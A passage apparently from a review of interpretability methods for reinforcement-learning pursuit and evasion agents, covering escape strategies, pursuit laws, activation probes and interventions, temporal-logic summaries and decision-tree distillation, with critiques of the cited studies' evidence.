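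Let *R* be the radius of the field and η the dog's speed divided by the sheep's. Inside a circle of radius *R*/η, the sheep can go around the centre faster than the dog can, so it can reach a point directly opposite the dog. It then has to run *R* − *R*/η to the edge, while the dog has to run half the circumference, π*R*. The sheep arrives first if

η(*R* − *R*/η) < π*R*, or η < π + 1 ≈ 4.14.

In the main experiment, the field had a radius of 200, the dog ran 16 units per step and the sheep 8. A sheep opposite the dog at radius 100 needs 12.5 steps to get out, and the dog needs about 39 to reach the point where it exits.

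The escape limit of 4.14 that Xu and colleagues use applies only to a sheep that finishes by running straight outwards. The sheep can do better by leaving the inner circle along a tangent, away from the approaching dog. Its run is longer, at *R*√(1 − 1/η²), but the dog has to cover an angle of π + arccos(1/η). Setting the two times equal gives a limit of about 4.60. This path never takes the sheep closer to the centre, so the rules allow it. A learned sheep that escaped at a ratio of 4.3 would have found a better strategy than the published solution, but Xu and colleagues tested ratios only up to 4.

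The sheep learned by two methods. With a deep Q-network, it could only choose left or right, and a formula set the size of the turn. With DDPG, it chose the angle itself. It received 10 points for escaping, lost 10 for being caught, and lost a little for lingering.

| Sheep | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network with the steering formula | 7.36 |
| DDPG | 7.25 |
| Deep Q-network without the formula | 5.76 |
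| Random steering | 2.94 |
| Always straight outwards | 1.82 |

A sheep that runs straight out never lingers, so its average of 1.82 means it escaped about 59 per cent of the time. The best learned sheep must have escaped at least 87 per cent of the time. The sheep cannot escape from some starting positions, and Xu and colleagues did not calculate how often a sheep following their solution would have escaped from the same starting positions, so it is unclear how many of the learned sheep's failures were mistakes.

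The escape rates also don't show whether the sheep learned the calculated strategy. Xu and colleagues plotted some of its tracks but did not compare them step by step with the solution. The steering formula contains part of the theory, since it makes turns smaller near the edge and reduces them to zero when the sheep is opposite the dog. The sheep trained with DDPG did nearly as well without the formula, so its tracks would be better evidence of what the sheep had learned.

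A fair comparison would have to allow for several winning moves. A sheep near the edge with the dog far away can escape by running to any point on a stretch of the edge, though straight outwards is quickest. Researchers could do this by counting the moves that turn a winning position into a losing one, as chess programs do to identify blunders.

### Evaders that lead pursuers into collisions

When the pursuers follow a known law, evaders can learn to exploit it. In *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Llanes, Williams and colleagues (2026), at Georgia Tech and Sandia National Laboratories, trained evader drones to reach a goal defended by an equal number of pursuers. The pursuers had stronger controls and followed one of two fixed laws. Each pursuer received only its own state and its target's position and velocity, so it couldn't avoid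 its partners.

The version of pure pursuit that they used sets the acceleration to

**a** = *K*ₚ(**p**ᴇ − **p**ᴘ) + *K*ᵥ(**v**ᴇ − **v**ᴘ),

plus a term that cancels gravity, where **p** and **v** are positions and velocities. The second term makes the pursuer match the evader's velocity, so it doesn't always head straight for the evader. The other law, augmented proportional navigation, responds to the rotation of the line and adds the part of the evader's acceleration that is perpendicular to the line.

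The table shows the share of evaders that reached the goal.

| Game | Evaders trained against | Pure pursuit | Augmented proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | The full team | 96.5% | 94% |
| 2 against 2 | One pursuer | 23% | 9.5% |
| 2 against 2 | No pursuers | 14% | 11% |
| 4 against 4 | The full team | 86% | 54% |
| 4 against 4 | One pursuer | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| 4 against 4 | No pursuers | 6% | 8% |

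Llanes and colleagues attribute the high success rates to evaders leading pursuers into one another. They describe evaders in the larger game grouping together, encircling the pursuers and turning abruptly so that the pursuers bunch up and crash. They support this explanation with plots of simulated games and one flight with four real drones. In that flight, the evaders passed the pursuers, led them into a collision and turned back to the goal. The software counted a collision when the pursuers came within 0.5 metres of each other, compared with 0.2 metres in the simulations.

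The comparisons in the table are good evidence that training against a full team matters. They don't show that collisions between pursuers caused the evaders' success, because the evaders could also have learned to dodge better, and the paper doesn't report collision counts. The simplest check would be to count how many pursuers crashed in each game. A stronger check would be to let pursuers pass through each other in test games. If the evaders' success rate then fell sharply, collisions would explain much of their advantage.

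The reward is one reason such a strategy would arise. In the smaller game, the evaders earned 10 points for each pursuer in a collision and 30 for each evader that reached the goal, before Llanes and colleagues scaled the total by the size of the teams. In the larger game, they earned 20 for each pursuer in a collision. The evaders could therefore learn to cause crashes without discovering that crashes would help them reach the goal. Retraining them without the collision points would show whether they could discover this.

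Llanes and colleagues also suggest that the evaders exploited the law's response to their acceleration, because the evaders used vertical movement to lead the pursuers in the real flight. One flight is little evidence, but the idea is easy to test because the law is known. A researcher could remove the acceleration term from the pursuers, keep the trained evaders unchanged, and see whether the vertical movement still drew the pursuers together.

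### One path, several explanations

Ghose and colleagues show that a target's movement affects how easily pursuit laws can be distinguished. They filmed eight big brown bats making 30 captures, half of free-flying mantises and half of mealworms on a moving tether. In one chase of an erratic mantis, the bat's heading and bearing kept changing while the direction of the line from bat to mantis stayed nearly constant, as constant absolute target direction requires. In a chase of a mealworm that moved smoothly along an arc, heading and bearing both became steady, and the researchers found it difficult to distinguish this law from constant bearing. Trained evaders that run in straight lines would create the same problem.

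Ghose and colleagues propose a mechanism for the bats' flight paths that doesn't require a model of the insect's future motion. A bat keeps its head pointed at its prey, so it could steer so that its head doesn't rotate in space. The paths look predictive because at every instant they lead to where the insect would be if it held its course. Similar paths can serve different purposes. Biologists have interpreted them in dragonflies as camouflage, but a bat gives itself away with its sonar, and Ghose and colleagues think that it follows this path to catch insects quickly.

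Different steering rules can also lead to the same path. Proportional navigation turns the pursuer at *N* times the rate at which the line rotates:

dθ/d*t* = *N* dα/d*t*.

If *N* is 1, the heading and the line turn at the same rate, so the bearing stays constant. If the pursuer also starts by facing the evader, the result is pure pursuit. If *N* is large, the pursuer turns sharply when the line rotates even slightly, which keeps the line's direction nearly constant. The three laws are therefore special cases of one rule, and a learned pursuer may fall somewhere between them.

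Justh and Krishnaprasad's own rule multiplies the rate of rotation by the distance as well, so the pursuer steers more strongly when it is far away. They prove that if the pursuer is faster, the evader's turning is limited and the gain is high enough, this rule brings Γ as close to −1 as desired in finite time. Under both rules, the pursuer goes straight once the line has stopped rotating, so a recording of only that part of the chase can't show which rule the pursuer is using. A recording that includes sudden turns at different distances might.

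A pursuit law can fit an agent's path without explaining why training produced that path. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, calculate the best path for several rewards in a simplified model where the pursuer plans its whole movement in advance. If the reward penalises only effort and the final distance from the target, the best path is a straight line towards the target's predicted final position. If the reward also penalises distance along the way heavily enough, the best path stays close to the target, a strategy they call chasing.

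Vos's reward penalised distance at every step, which might explain the drone's direct approach. But a drone trained without that penalty had a similar average Γ (−0.28, compared with −0.31 with the penalty) when each drone played the insect it had trained with. These averages cover whole games, so they are too crude to rule out the explanation.

Vastola and Rajan also show that agents in their model tend to learn to reach the target before they refine their path. If this holds for neural networks, a pursuer that already succeeds in most chases may still be changing its route, so the pursuit law that fits it best may change with further training.

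A fitted law is most useful for predicting play outside the data used to fit it. A researcher could estimate *N* from chases of evaders that curve gently, then predict how the pursuer will turn when an evader suddenly reverses. If the predictions hold, the law describes the policy well in those situations too. That success still wouldn't show that the network itself predicts where the evader will go. Vos's network received the rotation rate of the line of sight as an input, so it could have kept the line steady by turning in proportion to that rate.

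## Looking inside the network

To find out how a network computes the turns that a pursuit law describes, researchers record its activations, which are the numbers its units output as the network converts an observation into an action. In a feed-forward network, each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change at every step of a game. Researchers can record every activation exactly and change any of them during a game.

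### From activations to named strategies

Allen (2021), in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection*, grouped a pursuer's games by its network's activations. The target held a nearly constant course and did not try to escape. The pursuer's top speed was 2 metres per second, and the target's was set randomly between 0 and 8. The pursuer won by coming within 50 metres of the target and lost if the target got more than 1,200 metres away or 500 one-second steps ran out. Its network's 18 inputs gave noisy estimates of both players' positions and velocities, and the uncertainty about the target's. After 30,000 training games, the pursuer caught more than twice as many targets as a script that always headed straight for the target.

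Allen's method has four steps:

1. Record the outputs of all 702 units (400 and 300 in the two hidden layers, plus the two actions) at each of 500 steps. This gives 351,000 numbers per game.
2. Reduce these to two numbers with an algorithm called UMAP. It links each game to the 100 most similar games, with a strength of exp(−max(0, *d* − ρ)/σ), where *d* is the distance between the two games' activations. The algorithm sets ρ and σ separately for each game, so that every game has at least one strong link. It then arranges the games on a flat map that preserves the links as well as possible.
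3. Divide the map into 13 groups by *k*-means clustering. The algorithm picks 13 centres at random, assigns each game to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. Look at the paths in each group and name what they have in common.

Allen called one group "head-on approaches" and another "L-shaped maneuvers". In an L-shaped game, the pursuer closed in at right angles to the target's course and then turned about 90 degrees towards the target. The pursuer won every game in both groups. In another group, the pursuer travelled a long way but never captured the target.

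The link between groups and outcomes is partly a result of the method. A standard check on how tightly the games cluster allowed from 9 to 14 groups, and Allen chose 13 because it best separated wins from losses. *K*-means would also produce 13 groups from data with no distinct clusters.

The groups may also reflect how the games began. In the head-on group, the target usually started by moving towards the pursuer. The script that headed straight for the target did about as well as the trained pursuer from such positions, and its paths would presumably have looked head-on too. The games in which the target got too far away tended to begin with the pursuer far behind a faster target. Allen rightly presents these relations as a sign that the groups make sense, but a classifier given only the starting positions and speeds might identify many of the groups just as well.

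Allen also ran UMAP on the pursuer's actions alone, 1,000 numbers per game, and found that wins and losses overlapped more than they did with activations. She concludes that activations are more informative than actions about how a game will turn out. But this network has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current observation, which includes both players' estimated positions. Activations recorded up to the end of a game may therefore separate wins from losses just because they reflect whether the pursuer got close to the target. Running UMAP on the 18 observed numbers would show whether the hidden layers add anything.

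### A measure of commitment

Allen also wanted to know whether a pursuer that wavers between strategies does worse. Her measure of wavering is Shannon entropy, which for a set of probabilities *p*ₜ is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ ln *p*ₜ.

She calculated it for each unit over the time steps of a game, added up the results for all 702 units, and called the negative of the total "commitment". Every game with a commitment above −342 was a win. Commitment was significantly higher in wins than in games that ran out of time (*p* = 0.001) or games in which the target got too far away (*p* = 2 × 10⁻⁸).

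This probably does not measure commitment. Activations are not probabilities, so the software function Allen used divides a unit's activations by their sum before calculating entropy. The table shows the resulting entropy for a unit whose activation is either zero or a fixed positive value.

| When the unit is active | Entropy |
|---|---|
| At all 500 steps | ln 500 = 6.21 |
| For 250 steps in a row | ln 250 = 5.52 |
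| At every second step | ln 250 = 5.52 |
| At one step only | 0 |

The steadiest unit has the highest entropy, so it counts as the least committed. Entropy ignores the order of the steps, so a unit that switches on once and stays on for half the game scores the same as one that flickers throughout but is on for the same total time. The division also removes differences in strength between units, so a barely active unit counts as much as a strongly active one.

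The length of the game also affects the score. If a capture ends the game after 100 steps, a steady unit contributes ln 100, or 4.61, about a quarter less than in a full-length game. Wins could therefore score higher than time-outs just because they are shorter. Length is a less obvious explanation for the other comparison, since games in which the target gets away also end early. Allen's groups fit the idea of commitment only loosely. One group with low commitment won every game, and one with high commitment often lost because the target got too far away.

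### What a probe can show

A probe tests for a particular piece of information in the activations, whereas clustering looks for any pattern. The probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. For example, a linear probe for a position computes *A***h** + **b**, where **h** is the list of activations and training sets the numbers in *A* and **b**. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one could compute the quantity from the activations even if the network never did.

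Even a simple probe needs a baseline. The evader in *Simple Tag* observes the relative positions of its pursuers, so a probe could probably recover them from the first hidden layer of the evader's network even before training, when the weights are random. Researchers usually train a second probe on the raw observation and measure how much more accurate the first one is.

Predicting the future is a harder test, but success does not prove that the agent plans. Suppose an evader runs anticlockwise around the centre of the arena and takes 24 steps per lap. If it is at (*x*, *y*) now, it will be at (−*y*, *x*) six steps later. Its position any number of steps ahead is a fixed rotation of its current position, which a linear probe can compute. The probe could therefore predict where the evader will be in 100 steps, even if the evader is only following a rule for its next turn.

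A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose one unit in a hidden layer outputs the distance to the nearest pursuer, and the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero. A probe can read the distance perfectly from that unit, but the unit has no effect on the action. Clusters and the maps that Tsutsui and colleagues coloured by distance have the same limitation.

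### Foraging under threat

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues combined probes with a detailed study of behaviour. They trained agents in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares that is new in every episode. An agent can observe only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and survive predators, which appear near food and chase the agent when it is in their line of sight. At each step the agent receives 0.5 points if its health, food, water and energy are all above half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. It receives no direct reward for avoiding predators.

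The agent's network is recurrent, which means it passes a list of 512 numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. This lets the agent retain information about places that are out of view. Agents with feed-forward networks got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

The trained agents began each episode by looping out from the starting point and back, each time in a new direction. Later they mostly travelled directly between food patches they had already found. To see how they chose among patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, their food. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators, but this effect was much weaker, with a coefficient of about 0.09 in size, compared with 0.6 for recency and 0.53 for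 cows. The standard errors are all about 0.03, which suggests that the variables are on similar scales. The regression explained only a modest part of the choices, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.12.

The researchers also trained agents that could not injure predators. These agents moved in much the same way as those that could, and survived about as long, so evasion seems to be the agents' main defence.

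Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an agent's past and future positions from its current hidden state. They fitted each probe to the first 75 per cent of the steps in an episode and tested it on the rest, so that it could not succeed just because neighbouring steps are similar. The probes beat the baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They worked across different arenas and became more accurate as the agents' training progressed. These probes predicted positions relative to the starting point; similar probes for positions relative to the agent's own body did no better than chance.

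In an article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the predictions of future position a strong indicator of planning. They point out that behaviour alone can rarely show whether an agent plans, because an agent walking towards food might have planned its route or might be deciding where to go at each step. The probes leave much of the same uncertainty. Their baseline used the average distance an agent moves, and a probe might beat that using only the agent's current position. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena can't go any further east, so it will probably be further west 50 steps later. A more demanding baseline would be a second probe that uses the agent's current position and its last few moves.

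One of the controls also suggests a simpler explanation, that the probes found position information because the researchers had given the network an extra training objective, to predict its own position relative to the starting point. When they trained agents without this objective, the probes' accuracy fell to chance for both past and future positions. These agents still moved in much the same way, although they did worse in large arenas. The movement patterns therefore don't depend on the position information, or at least not on having it in a form that a linear probe can read. The drop in performance is evidence that tracking position helps in large arenas, but it comes from comparing separately trained networks and doesn't show how any one agent chose its route.

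### Changing a plan in Sokoban

To test whether a network uses some information, a researcher can change the activations that carry it and check whether the agent's actions change as predicted. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a very different game from pursuit because it has no opponent. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

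The agent's network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. Nothing in its design simulates the game ahead of time. Bush and colleagues suspected that it had nevertheless learned to plan, and trained probes to predict two things about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game, and from which direction
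- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction.

In each case the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The probe calculates a score **w**ₖ · **g** for each answer *k*, where **g** is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and picks the answer with the highest score. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions improved during the wait, as one would expect if the network were refining a plan.

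For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route to the solution. Left alone, the agent took the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Adding **w**ₖ to **g** raises the score for answer *k* by exactly |**w**ₖ|², because

**w**ₖ · (**g** + **w**ₖ) = **w**ₖ · **g** + |**w**ₖ|².

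This guarantees that the probe's reading moves towards the new answer, but not that the agent's behaviour changes. The researchers counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length. The table shows the success rates over 200 puzzles of each type, averaged over five sets of vectors.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
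|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are an important control because they often worked too. Their success rates varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent's route. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid them. The probe vectors worked much more reliably, especially in the third layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a new plan along the long route after the intervention. These results are good evidence that the network uses the information to choose its route.

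The 200 puzzles of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be. The main results also come from one trained agent, but Bush and colleagues found similar effects in three others, including one with a more ordinary network that has no memory.

Those agents also show that choosing a layer to study by probe accuracy alone can mislead, because information can be readable in one layer but affect behavior through another. In an agent with nine layers, probes for the boxes' routes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but changing layer 6 redirected the boxes far more often than changing layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan but only layer 6 can alter it. In the network without memory, interventions worked very well at the first layer, although probes were more accurate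 at later ones.

### Interventions on agents that chase or flee

Bush and colleagues also studied a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the agent through a maze. The agent scores by eating food, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after it takes a pill. Probing for the agent's movements, which had worked in Sokoban, revealed little here. Probes were better at predicting which squares the agent would leave within the next 16 steps, and the predicted squares often formed a path towards a pill or an edible ghost. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary and report no interventions on the network, so it is unclear whether the agent uses these paths to escape.

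Other researchers have intervened on the network's inputs and outputs. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) studies evaders that learn to form groups. It first uses SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an action among the network's inputs, and finds that the relative position of the nearest pursuer has the strongest effect on turning. The researchers then hid some inputs, retrained the evaders, and concluded that grouping depends on relative positions and not on orientation. Retraining shows which information evaders need in order to learn to group, but the new networks may work differently from the original. Another test avoided this problem by keeping the trained evaders and fixing their forward acceleration at its maximum. They still formed compact groups, so at least these evaders do not need to control their acceleration to group.

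The experiment on a chasing agent that most resembles the Sokoban one seems to be in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). Two teams played tag, and the defenders had to tag the attackers before any attacker reached a goal. The attackers followed scripts, and only the defenders learned. The researchers built a layer into the defenders' network and trained its units to output human-defined concepts, such as which attacker to pursue, whether that attacker was within tagging range, and whether the attackers were sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random.

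During a game, a person can overwrite any of these values, and the rest of the network uses the new values to choose an action. Zabounidis and colleagues used this to correct mistakes, and report that it reduced errors when they moved the defenders from simulation to real robots. Overwriting a value could also test an explanation. If someone changes the value for which attacker to pursue from the first attacker to the second, the defender should turn towards the second.

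This would still show little about what an ordinary pursuer learns, because the researchers chose the concepts and trained the network to represent them. In one version, the actions depended only on the concepts, so the network had to use at least some of them. Another version had extra units that could carry other information past the concept layer. Zabounidis and colleagues expect overwriting to have less effect as the number of these units grows, because nobody can correct the information the units carry.

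The Sokoban method should also work on an ordinary evader. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes similar interventions on a small feed-forward network that learned to cross a grid by either of two routes. Some of the methods it compares contrast the activations from successful trips by each route and use the result to change a hidden layer without altering any weights. It also includes random changes as a control.

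A researcher could record the hidden-layer activations of an evader in *Simple Tag* when it is about to pass north of the nearest pursuer and when it is about to pass south. Subtracting the average southern activations from the average northern ones gives a vector to add to the hidden layer. If the evader has no memory, the researcher would have to add the vector at every step. The evader should then pass to the north more often than it does with random vectors of the same length.

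Even that result would have several explanations. The vector might change which gap the evader chooses, or it might just push the evader north in any situation. To tell these apart, the researcher could place an obstacle so that the evader has to move south first to reach the northern gap. The evader should go around the obstacle if it is heading for the gap, but run into it if the vector is only pushing it north. The vector might also act like a false reading of the pursuer's position. The researcher can test this by moving the pursuer in the evader's observation, which should then have much the same effect as the vector.

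## Simpler models that describe or replace the policy

Researchers can study a simpler model instead of the network's activations. Some summarise an agent's games in a formal language that people can read. Others train a small, readable model to copy the network, or build the agent itself from readable parts. A summary or copy is useful only if it matches the original policy, a property called fidelity. Researchers can measure how often the simple model picks the same action, whether it wins as often, and whether the match holds against new opponents, and a model can pass one of these tests but fail another.

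### Describing play in temporal logic

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) uses temporal logic, a language for stating when things happen, to describe recorded games. It reduces each step to a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an enemy is close, and combines the features with a few operators.

| Operator | True at a given step if |
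|---|---|
| X(φ) | φ holds at the next step |
| F(φ) | φ holds at this step or a later one |
| G(φ) | φ holds at this step and all later ones |
| U(φ, ψ) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step until then |

G is too strict for most agents because a single exception makes it false. Sequeira and colleagues therefore add a soft version that requires φ to hold for only a given fraction of a given number of steps.

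For a chase, let *near* mean that a pursuer is within 0.4 of the evader, and *left* that the evader is turning left. One description would be

F(*near* AND X(G(*left*; 10 steps, 80%))).

This means that at some point a pursuer is near, and the evader then turns left in at least eight of the next ten steps.

A program finds such formulas by filling in templates. One template links a condition to the action that follows it, as in this example. The other uses U to link an action to a goal that the agent reaches by continuing it. The program scores each formula by comparing the agent with one that acts at random. If the formula holds in a share *p* of the agent's games and a share *q* of the random agent's, the score is

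*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

or zero if *p* is below *q*. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.1, the score is 1.36.

Before the search, the method groups the games so that it can describe each way of playing separately. It represents each game by how often and how early each condition occurred, and by how closely one action tended to follow another. It then repeatedly merges the most similar games.

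Sequeira and colleagues tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which the agent's army tries to destroy an enemy command centre. They wrote an expert agent with six known rules. Under one rule, it attacked the command centre directly if the middle lane was clear and nobody was defending the building. For the group of games where this rule mostly applied, the method produced a formula stating that the expert's ground units targeted an undefended command centre for about 60 steps in a row. The formula held in 78 per cent of these games and in 1 per cent of the random agent's games. This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the features partly with the expert's rules in mind, which someone studying a learned evader could not do.

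The descriptions of the trained agent are weaker. For its largest group, 535 of 900 games, one formula links the absence of a certain enemy vehicle to an attack on the command centre. The formula held in 79 per cent of games, compared with 24 per cent for the random agent. But it requires the agent to target the command centre for only one step in the game, and the agent may also have targeted it while the vehicles were present.

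In many of these games, the agent's units also wandered around the middle of the map. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this to indecision because the search found no formula that described a purpose for it. But the search may have missed a purpose that can't be expressed with its two templates and 51 features.

The chase formula has a similar weakness, because it holds even if the evader turns left after one approach and right after nine others. A stricter version, G(*near* ⇒ X(G(*left*; 10 steps, 80%))), requires the left turn every time. But an evader that always circles anticlockwise satisfies this version whatever the pursuers do. The formula would also score well, since a random agent doesn't circle. To test whether the evader is responding to the pursuer, a researcher would have to compare how often it turns left with and without a pursuer nearby, and repeat the comparison with new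 pursuers.

### Copying networks into decision trees

A decision tree can play the game, because its yes-or-no questions can lead to actions as well as labels. Researchers can therefore test whether it wins as often as the agent, which they can't do with a temporal formula. In an evader's tree, one question might be whether the first pursuer is to the evader's left. If so, the next might be whether the evader is already close to the right-hand edge. The evader might then push up if it is and right if it isn't. A tree with four levels of questions has at most 16 end points, so a person can read all of it.

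*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a method for copying a single agent's network into a tree. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended it to games with several agents. Their simpler version, IVIPER, copies each agent separately while networks control all the others. MAVIPER copies a whole team together:

1. Play games with the team's current trees, or with the networks in the first round.
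2. For every situation that arose, record the action each network would have chosen, and add it to a growing dataset.
3. Draw a sample that favours situations where a mistake is costly. The weight of a situation is the critic's value for the network's action minus its value for the worst action, averaged over what the other side might do.
4. Grow the trees one level at a time, taking turns. Before adding a question to one tree, predict what the teammates' finished trees would do, and drop the situations in which too few of them would match their networks.
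5. Repeat for up to 100 rounds and keep the team of trees that performs best.

In the chasing game, two pursuers faced two faster evaders for 25 steps, with two obstacles. Milani and colleagues changed the observations so that the agents mostly received only the signs of relative positions, such as whether a pursuer was to the left or right. These observations suit a decision tree, but evaders could not directly observe how far away a pursuer was, so these networks may be easier to copy than those in the standard game.

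The table shows the average touches per game. The trees have up to four levels, and the plain copies are trees trained only on recordings of the networks' games.

| Pursuers | Network evaders | MAVIPER evaders | IVIPER evaders | Plain-copy evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 2.54 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 5.82 |
| MAVIPER trees | 1.37 | 2.28 | 3.49 | 2.41 |
| IVIPER trees | 0.88 | 1.95 | 2.46 | 2.17 |
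| Plain copies | 0.61 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

Against the network evaders, the MAVIPER pursuers made 54 per cent as many touches as the networks they copied. The MAVIPER evaders performed more like the networks they copied, since the network pursuers touched them only 9 per cent more often than the original evaders. Replacing one agent reduces performance less than replacing a team. When a single MAVIPER tree with up to six levels played among networks, its team kept more than three quarters of its original performance.

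Milani and colleagues wanted trees that could replace the networks, so they measured performance, not how often tree and network chose the same action. A tree can perform as well as the network it copies while choosing different actions, and some trees perform better. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a faster successor to MAVIPER, trees controlled the traffic lights at seven junctions. The average queue length was 19.8 with the trees and 23.0 with the networks, so the two can't always have chosen the same signals.

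A tree can therefore mislead readers about the network it copies. In another of Milani and colleagues' games, two defenders guard two targets. Each defender's MAVIPER tree relied mostly on information about a different target, which looks like a division of labour, but their IVIPER trees both relied mostly on information about the same target. Both methods copied the same networks, so the two sets of trees can't both show how those networks divided the work.

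### How small errors grow

The plain copies show why a tree should be tested against several opponents. Against MAVIPER pursuers, the plain-copy evaders did nearly as well as the MAVIPER evaders, at 2.41 touches per game to 2.28. Against network pursuers, they were touched more than twice as often as the MAVIPER evaders, even though the plain copies had learned from games against network pursuers.

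Those recordings contain only situations that arose while a network controlled the evader. If the tree turns one step too late, the pursuer may be closer than it ever was in the recordings. The tree would then have no relevant examples, and its next action would be more likely to be wrong too.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose a tree has a probability ε of making its first mistake at each step, and that this mistake spoils the rest of the game. The average number of spoiled steps in a game of *T* steps is

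Σ (1 − (1 − ε)^*t*), for *t* from 1 to *T*.

If ε is 1 per cent, a game of 25 steps has 3 spoiled steps on average, and a game of 100 steps has 37. Real mistakes are often less serious, because the evader may recover or several actions may have been equally good.

VIPER and its successors reduce the problem with DAgger, a technique that lets the tree play and records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches. DAgger has a performance guarantee for some kinds of model, but *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* points out that decision trees do not meet its conditions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses DAgger to copy a policy into a tree, and a language model then describes the agent's behaviour based on the tree. The explanation may be wrong where the tree differs from the policy.

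A tree trained with DAgger against one team of pursuers may still encounter unfamiliar situations against another. For Sharma and colleagues' evader, a researcher could use a tree as the simple rule, fitting it to games against the trained pursuers and then testing it against three Chasers.

### Accurate trees are hard to read

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured how often decision trees chose the same action as the networks they were distilled from. The networks controlled five simulated drones that exchanged messages while searching a 20×20 grid for three stationary targets. Given hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the trees matched the networks in 97.9 per cent of 20,000 situations kept out of training. With only the raw observations, agreement was 78.2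 per cent.

Farooq and Iqbal also give a limit on how much such a copy can differ from its network over a game. The tree and network play the same game until they first disagree. The probability of any disagreement in *H* steps is at most *H* times the error rate, so the probability of an event such as a collision can differ between the two by no more than that. With 200 steps and an error rate of 2.1 per cent, the limit is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. If disagreements were independent, a drone's tree would match its network at every step in only 1.4 per cent of 200-step games.

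The actual differences were much smaller. Farooq and Iqbal calculated a collision probability of 0.3 per cent for the trees and measured 0.2 per cent for the networks. The probability of finding all three targets was 43.8 per cent for the trees and 48.2 per cent for the networks. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, which helps explain why collisions were about equally rare. Average agreement doesn't capture this because it counts a wrong turn next to another drone the same as one in open space. It can also be high for trivial reasons. If a drone moved right 80 per cent of the time, a tree that always moved right would agree with it 80 per cent of the time.

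The targets never moved, so these results don't show how well agreement would hold in a chase. Farooq and Iqbal also limit their conclusions to drones that start at random positions rather than in clusters.

Each of their trees contains about 1,800 questions. A person can follow the 15 or fewer that lead to a particular action, but can't keep all 1,800 in mind to describe how the drone plays in general. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar objection to large VIPER trees. Farooq and Iqbal suggest reading only small parts of a tree, with 8 to 15 questions each, that lead to likely collisions. Limiting the whole tree to ten levels lowered agreement to 91.2 per cent, with about four times as many errors as the unrestricted tree.

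For some tasks, even a large tree performs much worse than the network it copies. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed trees of size up to 1,024, but a tree copied from a network that controls a simulated running robot earned 5,023 points, compared with the network's 8,898. Readability also needs testing. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses a computer to estimate how easily a person could work through a policy, but does not test this with people.

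### Pursuers built from three forces

A policy built from readable parts needs no copy. Lehis, Siam and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Head DDPG for Pursuit-Evasion with Interpretable Behavioral Decomposition*, trained ten pursuers to catch two evaders on a 20×20 grid. Each pursuer moves according to

**F** = α**F**(pursuit) + β**F**(cohesion) + γ**F**(separation).

The pursuit force has length 1 and points towards the nearest evader in range. The cohesion force points towards teammates that are in range but not too close. The separation force points away from all agents within a short radius, including evaders, and grows as they get closer. Fixed formulas compute the forces, and a neural network computes the weights α, β and γ from the pursuer's observation. A softmax makes the weights positive and add up to 1. The pursuer then moves up, down, left or right, whichever is closest to the direction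 of **F**.

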